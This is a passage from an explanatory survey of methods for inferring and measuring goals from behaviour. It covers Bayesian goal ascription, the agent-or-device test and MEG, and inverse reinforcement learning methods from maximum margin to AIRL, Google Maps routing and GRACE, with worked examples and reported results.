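A pattern of cells comes with no record of actions, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to have a goal. Oesterheld follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in equating a thing's goal with its purpose. He reads the hypothesis $u$ as "somebody who wanted to maximise $u$ chose this structure". $P(\text{structure}\mid u)$ is then the probability that an approximately rational chooser with that aim would pick the structure.

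This explains why we don't credit objects with wanting to increase entropy, although nearly everything does increase it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible structures, of which 900 increase entropy equally well and 10 build a certain kind of nest equally well. Someone who wanted to increase entropy would pick each of the 900 with a probability of about 1 in 900, while someone who wanted that kind of nest would pick each of the 10 with a probability of 1 in 10. A structure that does both therefore supports the nest hypothesis about 90 times as strongly. Likewise, in the hallway example, wanting nothing is compatible with every possible record, so that hypothesis gives each record a low probability.

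The prior deals with the opposite problem, a utility function tailored to the structure in question. Such a function can have a very high likelihood, but it usually needs a long description, so Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior to penalise it. He also hopes that structures we'd regard as meaningless will get most of their probability from constant utility functions, which assign every history the same utility.

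That last part is more a hope than a result. Nobody can compute the formula, even for a small automaton, so it is hard to check which utility functions it would assign to a rock. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He also leaves open how to calculate $P(\text{structure}\mid u)$, which would require an agreed theory of rational choice.

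### The best of a poor list

Posteriors add up to 1 even when every candidate fits badly. Suppose a second visitor also comes ten times. She goes to the snack on five visits, and on the other five she goes right, looks into the hallway, turns back and leaves with nothing. The log-likelihoods are −10.40 for wanting nothing, −14.74 for only the snack, −17.62 for both and −21.16 for only the book. With equal priors, the posterior for wanting nothing is 0.99.

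An observer who stopped there would have learned very little despite being very confident, because the winning goal predicts each of her choices no better than a coin toss. Yet her behaviour in the hallway is perfectly regular, and a policy that goes right half the time and then always turns back would score −6.93. She may be looking for someone who usually sits in the hallway, which wasn't on the list of goals.

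The first visitor's record scores −12.48 under coin tosses and −5.00 under the best possible fixed policy, which goes right 80 per cent of the time and then always on. The book goal's score of −6.15 is about 85 per cent of the way from the first score to the second. The observer needs outside comparisons like these to tell whether a goal fits well. Researchers have proposed several, most of which start from Dennett's work.

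### Agent or device

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its composition and the laws of physics (the *physical stance*), work from what it was built to do (the *design stance*), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do (the *intentional stance*). On his view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour.

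*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A stone falls along a parabola, and Newton's laws explain that shape while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Even though this network does no lookahead, a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

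Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent by comparing two families of explanation for its behaviour. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* takes the best action for some goal most of the time and another action otherwise. Each family's likelihood is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their priors. Each family starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates that probability from the observed behaviour.

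One experiment used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device were over 200 million to one. For one that went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to one. Another system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favoured an agent, at nearly 100,000 to one, because the long, awkward route was hard to explain as a set of reactions.

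Another system headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. The agent family fitted this behaviour far better than the device family did when agents could change goals (a log-likelihood of −30.3 against −64.5), but far worse when each agent had to keep the same goal throughout (−92.1). The verdict therefore depended on which kinds of agent the observer had allowed for, and also on which goals. A system that follows walls is classified as a device, but "keep away from walls" wasn't among the four goals, so the test never compared the device with an agent that had that goal.

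This test, too, only picks the better of two explanations, as the paper's last example shows. For a system that moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. The log-likelihoods were −141.6 for devices and −144.1 for agents, both worse than the −138.6 from guessing each move with probability one quarter, so neither family explained the behaviour.

The priors are also a problem. Under Solomonoff's prior, a device can be any program, including one that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner, which is fixed, to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time, but it doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything might look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty on the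 length of the agent's goal. This is reasonable, but nothing about the observed system determines how large the adjustment should be.

### Goal-directedness as a gain over chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a device's predictions. They define a system as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its behaviour well.

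An agent with a goal may still be incompetent, so they need predictions for every level of success. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In an MDP these are the soft-optimal policies described earlier, one for each value of the rationality parameter $\beta$. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the best predictive score that any of them reaches, minus the score for random guessing:

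$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the behaviour it produces, $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the utility function $U$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

The paper's running example is a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with $\beta=\ln 2$. This policy gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives them −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

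Because MEG fits $\beta$ separately for each utility function, doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the cheese-loving mouse would seem more strongly directed at cheese worth 2 than at cheese worth 1. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is never negative and is 0 for a random policy or for any utility function the system can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives more chances to collect evidence. A score of 5 may therefore be high in one environment and low in another.

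If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest MEG over a class of candidate functions. The candidates can be functions of chosen variables, such as where the cheese ends up. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known-utility and unknown-utility versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility version, they trained a small neural network to find the best-fitting utility function of the agent's position.

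The first test used policies that choose the best action except for a fraction of the time, when they act at random. As that fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0, and MEG for the fitted utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Both should fall as behaviour becomes more random, but 2.4 is surprisingly low given that a fully optimal policy scored 37.8. The behaviour model probably explains much of this gap, because it assumes a soft-optimal agent, which rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. These policies were as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG was much higher for the fitted utility function, presumably because that function could assign high utility to some of the blunders.

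In the second experiment the policies were all optimal, and the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, which is Oesterheld's point about entropy again. The scores for the true reward broadly show this, although the last one rises slightly. The scores for the fitted function stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks strongly directed at a narrower goal consisting of those squares alone. At four squares, the narrower goal scores nearly twice as high as the reward for which the policy is actually optimal. (In the first row the fitted function scores lower than the true reward, which can only mean that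 the network's search missed the best answer.)

MEG can also be higher for a means than for the end it serves. Suppose the colleague's route affects the coffee she drinks only through the café she reaches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such a case her MEG for the café must be at least as high as her MEG for the coffee. They see this as an advantage, because an observer who suspects a system of having a plan for next week can look for signs of it tomorrow. But a high score can't show whether a goal is the system's final aim or a step towards another.

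### Systems that avoid the goal

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also has a MEG of 0.19 with respect to cheese, and one that always avoids it scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out in a footnote. It happens because they allow a negative $\beta$, which describes an agent that prefers worse options, so multiplying every utility by −1 leaves MEG unchanged, just as doubling does.

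The tie is exact only if there is a single worst option. If there are four exits with cheese behind one of them, a mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. For a mouse that always avoids the cheese, the best prediction is one third for each of the other exits, so its MEG is $\ln 4-\ln 3$, or 0.29. There are usually more ways to miss a target than to hit it, so in most realistic settings an avoider will score well below a pursuer. An avoider will still score above a mouse that wanders at random.

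How much this matters depends on what the observer asks. The unsigned score is right for the question "does this mouse's behaviour have anything to do with cheese?", because a mouse that never runs into the cheese must be detecting it. The score also works when the utility function is unknown, because "no cheese" is one of the candidates. It misleads only when someone names a goal and takes a high score to mean that the system is pursuing it. One fix, suggested in the footnote, is to make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. Forbidding negative values of $\beta$ would also work, but a mouse that avoids cheese would then score 0, the same as one that wanders at random.

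Two later measures have a direction built in. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. On this scale 1 is full use, 0 is random behaviour, and negative scores are worse than random. A clumsy system that does its best can still score near 1. The measure requires a separate estimate of the system's abilities, and a score above 1 means that the estimate was wrong. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proposes an *intention quotient* for a stated outcome:

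$$\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

where $P_\pi$ is the probability that the system brings the outcome about, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available policy would give. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets 0.8, one that tosses a coin gets 0.5, and one that always avoids it gets 0. The thesis calls the denominator the *agency* the system has in that state. If it is small, the system's choices hardly affect the outcome, and there isn't enough evidence to call the behaviour intentional.

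### Counting the goals a policy would serve

MEG needs repeated planning for every utility function it tries. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for something cheaper and ask a different question. They draw policies in two ways. One draws a policy completely at random. The other draws a reward function at random and takes an optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

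$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random reward function})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}$$

A policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for more than its share of goals. No particular goal comes into it.

In the hallway example, each of the three endings (snack, book, leaving with nothing) gets a random value between −1 and 1. Going right is the better choice with probability 0.65, because it leads to the better of two endings. There are four possible policies, each drawn at random with probability 0.25. "Right, then on" is optimal for 32.5 per cent of reward functions, so it scores 0.325/0.25 = 1.3. "Left" combined with either plan for the hallway scores 0.7. Policies that keep options open therefore score higher, and a visitor who goes straight for the snack scores below the average of 1 for a randomly drawn policy.

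Larger problems have too many reward functions to count, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy was drawn. If the classifier estimates a probability $p$ that the policy came from a reward function, and the two sources are equally common, then $G=p/(1-p)$. Another version draws *sparse* reward functions, with rewards for only a few states or moves. This is again a simplicity prior, meant to keep convoluted goals from explaining everything.

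They tested it on random MDPs with ten states, four actions and the option of staying put in any state. The most useful clue for the classifier was how often a policy stayed put. Policies made from reward functions did this less often and passed through states with more exits, which fits the hallway calculation. In MDPs with less structure, however, the optimal policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, which left little difference for the ratio to measure.

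In a harder test, Xu and Rivera took trained policies for a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behaviour no longer made sense for any purpose. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays in one place. They also question whether the test used the right notion of incoherence. Even so, a measure of goal-directedness should give a lower score to a taxi that drives in circles.

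### Whether there is anything to measure

Several recent papers doubt that such measures can be objective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) begins with a mouse wandering in a grid that has no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the mouse seems to be pursuing it optimally. The same goes for a stone that can't move, and for a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it turns. These cases would be a problem for a measure based only on whether behaviour is optimal. MEG gives 0 in all three because every policy earns the same utility, so the only prediction available is random guessing and there is no gain over it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues' proof may cover the stone, but they think the black hole case depends on how one sets up the model.

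Their objection about detail is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. Each extra condition gives a slightly different goal, and ordinary behaviour rarely shows which one the mouse has. The CliffWorld results support this, since whenever the goal region had more than one square, a narrower goal scored higher than the one the policy was made for. An observer can sometimes separate two such goals by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for something else that is filling, but nobody can run an experiment for every possible distinction.

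They also point out that the usual models contain only one agent. If two mice are after the same cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, so the observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They argue that looking inside the system wouldn't be a simple solution either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only their raw weights couldn't tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against looking inside systems in general, because raw weights are about the least helpful way to present a network.

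Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of RL in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can seem to want 20 degrees, and a rock can seem to want to roll downhill. To exclude such cases, the observer needs an extra principle, such as simplicity or Dennett's test of usefulness, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, because its score is always relative to stated candidate goals.

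A goal's score depends heavily on the comparison with random guessing, as the broken thermostat shows. Suppose it could have chosen among fifty settings. "It wants 20 degrees" predicts its output perfectly, while random guessing would be right one time in fifty, so its MEG for that goal is as high as it can be. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions. They therefore advise measuring goals over other variables and warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces. Measuring the thermostat's goal over the room's temperature doesn't help if the setting determines that temperature. The agent-or-device test gets this case right, because "always output 20" is a very simple device and the goal adds nothing to it. But that test needs a list of devices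 and a penalty for each, and MEG was designed to do without them.

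## Searching a large space of goals

The observer could score the visitor's four candidate goals one at a time. But if the book and the snack can each be worth any amount, there are infinitely many candidates, so the observer needs a way to find good ones without scoring them all.

Most methods use a *double loop*. An inner loop solves the RL problem for one reward function. An outer loop compares the predicted behaviour with the observed behaviour, changes the reward function to reduce the mismatch, and stops when no change improves the fit. Rust searched for Harold Zurcher's costs this way.

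The inner loop takes most of the computation, since even one RL problem can be hard to solve. Much of the work on IRL since 2000 has gone into running that loop fewer times or less thoroughly.

### Ways to write down a goal

The most direct way to write down a reward function is as a table with one number per state. A table can express any goal that depends only on the state, but it gives an observer no idea how much the agent values states it has never visited.

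Most methods use *features* instead, which are measurable properties of a state or action, such as the length of a road or the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1 f_1(s,a)+\dots+\theta_k f_k(s,a)$$

The search is then over the $k$ weights. In the hallway example, with one feature for getting the book and one for getting the snack, every candidate goal is a point on a plane. The four earlier candidates are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Somebody has to choose the features, though, and these two can't represent the goal "a snack, but only if the book is out on loan".

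A neural network can learn such combinations from a raw description of the state, but people can't easily tell what the goal is from its weights. A short program can express conditions and sequences and still be readable. But people can't improve a program through small adjustments, as they can with weights, because changing one symbol may change the program's meaning entirely.

### Maximum margin

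Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the MDP apart from its rewards and knows what the agent does in every state. Call the observed action $a_1$ in each state, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and let the reward $R$ depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from Bellman's equation that the observed policy is optimal exactly when

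$$P_{a_1}V\ \ge\ P_a V\quad\text{for every action } a,\qquad\text{where } V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

In words, the observed action must lead to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. Since $V$ is linear in $R$, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, so the observer needs a further rule. Ng and Russell choose the reward function that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the largest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions that make this workable. One is a cap on the rewards, because otherwise doubling them would always double the margin. The other is the penalty on large rewards described earlier. A standard linear-programming solver then returns a table of rewards. This version uses no RL, because the observer already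 knows the policy and can compute its value directly.

When the observer has only recorded trajectories, the algorithm uses a double loop. As The Gradient explains, the reward is a weighted sum of features. The algorithm looks for weights under which the recorded trajectories earn more than every policy found so far, solves the RL problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the comparison set. The Brown slides describe this version as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

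A margin is a poor criterion for inconsistent behaviour. The visitor went to the book eight times and to the snack twice, so under any reward weights she earned an average of the two trips' values. That average can't exceed the value of the better trip, so no reward function makes her behaviour beat every alternative by a margin.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by not trying to find the right weights. For each policy $\pi$, they add up each feature along a trajectory, with the usual discount, and average over trajectories to get a list of totals, $\mu(\pi)$. If the expert's weights are $w$, the value of the policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward under all possible weights, so the method can match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's goal.

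The algorithm takes the MDP without its rewards, the features and the expert's average totals $\mu_E$. It starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

1. Find weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is close to zero.
3. Otherwise solve the RL problem for those weights, and add the resulting policy and its totals to the list.

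The output is a list of policies. A person can pick one, or a program can choose one at random for each trip, with probabilities set so that the average totals match the expert's.

The visitor's ten trips give discounted totals of 0.72 for the book and 0.2 for the snack. If the algorithm starts with a policy that goes right and then turns back, that policy's totals are both zero. The best separating weights for the book and the snack are then in the proportion 0.72 to 0.2, and the best policy for them goes to the book, with totals of 0.9 and 0. A mixture of these two policies can match the visitor's book total, so the next weights are 0 for the book and 1 for the snack, and the best policy goes left. A mixture that goes to the book on 80 per cent of trips and to the snack on 20 per cent now matches her totals exactly, so the algorithm stops. This mixture predicts her behaviour perfectly,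 but the last reward function the algorithm tried was "only the snack", which had the worst likelihood of the four earlier candidates.

In a more realistic test, one of the researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always went faster than the traffic and could steer to any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the policies and picked one for each style. Each chosen policy drove in recognisably the same style as the demonstration, including a "nasty" one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible.

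The fitted weights mostly made sense too. Two of the styles had the same collision rate in the demonstrations. One driver left the hard shoulder to hit cars in the right lane, and the fitted weight on collisions was 0.108. The other stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the fitted weights were only 0.009 on collisions and 0.81 on being in the middle lane. The algorithm distinguished deliberate crashes from careless ones because it also fitted where the car was the rest of the time.

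### Maximum entropy

Many different policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random distribution over paths that matches them, because any other choice would build in preferences that the data don't support. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

$$P(\text{path})\ \propto\ e^{\theta\cdot f(\text{path})}$$

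where $f(\text{path})$ is the path's feature totals. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more probable. The weights $\theta$ that match the totals are also the ones that maximise the likelihood of the record.

In 2010 Ziebart and others replaced this with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust explain that the original also counted randomness in the environment, so it predicted overly risk-seeking behaviour. The two methods give the same results on a road network, where a turn reliably leads to the next street. The causal version gives the soft-optimal policies described earlier and is nearly identical to the economists' model with hidden payoffs.

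To improve the weights, the observer follows the gradient, the direction in which the average log-likelihood per trajectory rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta=\mu_E-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. If drivers use motorways more than the current weights predict, the weight on motorways goes up. In each round, a backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, and a forward pass follows the resulting policy from the start and adds up the features along the way. The observer then moves the weights a little along the gradient. The output is a set of weights and the policy they imply.

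In the hallway, if we ignore the discount and set $\beta$ to 1, weights of zero make the three endings equally likely. The visitor got the book on 80 per cent of her trips and the snack on 20 per cent, so the gradient is $0.8-0.333=0.467$ for the book and $0.2-0.333=-0.133$ for the snack. A full step along the gradient brings the predictions to 46 and 25 per cent. Further steps bring them closer to the observed rates but never match them exactly. Because the visitor never left with nothing, the fit keeps improving as both weights grow, with the gap between them approaching $\ln 4$. A penalty on large weights stops this growth, and the training procedure that Ziebart and colleagues used has a similar effect.

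They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Twelve weeks of GPS records covered over 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips, of which they discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. The MDP had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination:

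| Model | Average share of distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice over ordinary values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

On average, the prediction got nearly 80 per cent of each route's distance right, though Rawat and Rust describe this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths. Guessing the fastest route already achieves 72 per cent, so the fitted preferences account for a fairly small part of the accuracy.

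Ziebart and colleagues attribute the weaker result for ordinary Boltzmann choice to *label bias*. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first turning. A model that chooses turning by turning gives the lone route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. A driver who habitually takes routes with few junctions could then appear indifferent, or an indifferent driver could appear to have that habit.

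### Running the inner loop only partly

The two passes of maximum entropy IRL need a list of all the states and the transition probabilities. The states of a robot arm can't be listed because its joint angles vary continuously. Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced *guided cost learning* for such cases in 2016. According to Rawat and Rust, the method uses demonstrations and sampled attempts by a learning policy as input, and represents the reward as a neural network.

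After each change to the reward, the inner loop improves the policy for only a few iterations instead of retraining it from scratch. This is reasonable because a small change to the reward usually requires only a small change in behaviour. But the half-trained policy takes some paths more or less often than the current reward function predicts, which would distort the gradient. The method corrects for this with *importance sampling*. If the policy takes a path twice as often as predicted, that path counts half as much in the average. The method outputs a reward network and a policy trained on it.

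The correction depends on the policy trying every path that matters. If the half-trained policy never makes some movement, reweighting cannot restore it, and the reward network may rate that movement far too highly without anyone noticing.

### Adversarial methods

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, replaces the comparison of feature totals with a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from those of a learning policy, and RL trains the policy to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. Training alternates between the two until the classifier does no better than chance. The method needs only demonstrations and an environment to train in, and it outputs a policy.

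It doesn't output a usable goal. The best possible classifier gives each state and action the score

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the policy reach that state and take that action. Once the policy has matched the expert, the score is one half everywhere and favours nothing. Earlier scores do favour some actions, but they also reflect how this particular environment moves the agent from state to state.

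*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), published by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, keeps the contest but gives the classifier a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. The terms with $h$ are meant to capture the value of ending up in a good position, so that $g$ represents only what the agent wants for its own sake. After training, the observer keeps $g$ as the reward function.

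Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" by disabling two of its legs after training. Rawat and Rust report that the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while AIRL's reward function allowed an agent to learn a new crawling gait. The agent with the AIRL reward was able to learn again after the change, so the result is evidence that the learned goal is portable rather than that the policy is better. The proof that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, covers only environments without chance and rewards that depend only on the state.

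Economists have also begun to use AIRL. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in paid instalments, in which the state includes the text of the chapter. The researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero, which fixed the scale for all other values. Their fitted model suggests that publishers should charge for gripping episodes and make weak ones free, so that readers get through the weak ones. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted to the control group also accurately predicted how people in a field experiment would change their behaviour, which is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to past choices.

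### Estimating the choices first

In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller published another way to avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly, which Rawat and Rust call the conditional choice probability estimator. The observer first estimates from the data how often the agent takes each action in each state. For Harold Zurcher, this would mean tabulating the share of engines he replaced at each mileage. Those shares also describe how he will act later, so the observer can work out the future consequences of each action without solving Zurcher's decision problem.

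Suppose a long record shows that the visitor goes right on 80 per cent of visits and, once in the hallway, goes on to the book 90 per cent of the time. Under the hidden-payoff model, with $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and leaving with nothing worth 0, the observer can find the weights of the book and the snack from these percentages without solving Bellman's equation. The odds in the hallway are 9 to 1, so the book must be worth $\ln(9)/2=1.10$. The visitor chooses it with probability 0.9, so the hallway is worth $0.9\times 1.10$ plus 0.16 for the hidden payoffs she can expect with her choices there, or 1.15 in total. Discounted to the entrance, that is 1.04. The odds at the entrance are 4 to 1, so the snack must be worth $\ln(4)/2=0.69$ less than that, or about 0.34.

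With $k$ features, the general method solves $k+1$ systems of linear equations at the start, one for each feature's future total and one for the hidden payoffs. It then fits the weights by maximum likelihood, much as in an ordinary regression.

However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the estimated goal. If the visitor never turned back in a short record, the estimated odds in the hallway would be infinite. To reduce these errors, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) recompute the choice probabilities from the fitted goal, fit again, and repeat. If this converges, it gives the same answer as the full double loop, usually with less computation. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that estimates the future totals directly from recorded moves between states, so the observer doesn't need the transition probabilities either.

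### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the route-preference model mentioned earlier. Its MDP has 200 million states, one for each road segment. The data are two weeks of trips made in the app's navigation mode, split by date into 110 million for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres and covered about 100 segments. Training the final model on a large cluster used the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing time on one graphics processor.

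The engineers learned a reward function instead of a policy because a policy needs separate directions for every destination. With a reward function, they could score every road once, store the scores, and use an ordinary route-finding program to find the best path. To make training manageable, they divided the world into regions with separate models and merged road segments where drivers had no choice of turn.

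The engineers also shortened the inner loop. Their algorithm allows for random choices over the next $H$ segments and assumes the single best route after that. With $H$ infinite it is maximum entropy IRL, with $H=1$ it is the choice model of Ramachandran and Amir, and with $H=0$ it is a maximum margin method. A horizon of $H=10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that drivers may weigh the nearby options and only approximate the rest, though that is a guess based on how well the model fits.

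The gain of 16 to 24 per cent is in *accuracy*, the share of trips for which the model's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took. It is measured against a baseline that minimises travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 24 per cent. The two-wheeler result comes only from the trial cities because the study had no worldwide data for those vehicles.

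Exact matching is a demanding test, since a route that differs by one side street counts as a failure. But the study didn't measure whether people arrived sooner or liked their routes better. The trips also came from people who were using navigation at the time. Many of them were presumably following a route the app had suggested, so matching their routes is partly matching the output of Google's existing system.

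In nine trial cities, the engineers compared several ways of writing down the reward for drivers:

| Reward function | Parameters (worldwide) | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per road segment or turn | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus individual weights | 360 million | 50.3% |

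The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. With the largest reward function, the new algorithm beat the next best by only 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The paper calls these differences statistically significant, but their p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some of the individual weights clearly compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, the model gave a large negative reward to a stretch of road that the map showed as drivable but that has flexible posts across it. Both weights improve the directions.

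### Goals as programs

A programmer could fix a mistake like that if the reward function were readable code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write such code. The model receives expert demonstrations, along with random trajectories for contrast, and writes Python functions that each take a state and return a number.

An evolutionary search then improves the functions. A fitness score based on the AIRL classifier measures how well each function gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The search picks functions at random, favouring fitter ones, and gives the language model their code and some states they scored badly. The language model writes a revised version, and the search keeps only the fittest functions for the next round.

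The method still has a double loop, but it runs RL much less often. It completes a whole evolutionary search before training an agent with the best function found. It then adds the agent's behaviour to the examples of what the expert doesn't do and starts the search again. This helps to catch functions with loopholes. If a function rewards a walking robot for keeping its head up, an agent may learn to stand still, and the next function then has to distinguish standing from walking.

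Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, by training agents on the finished reward functions and measuring how much of the true reward they earned:

| Simulated body | RL with the true reward | GRACE (GPT-4o) | GRACE (Qwen3-Coder) | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
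| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GAIL and AIRL had 200 demonstrations each. GRACE did slightly better than both on the hopper and clearly better than AIRL on the ant, but about 10 per cent worse than both on the humanoid. The walker results varied too much between runs to tell which method did better. Each reward function took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

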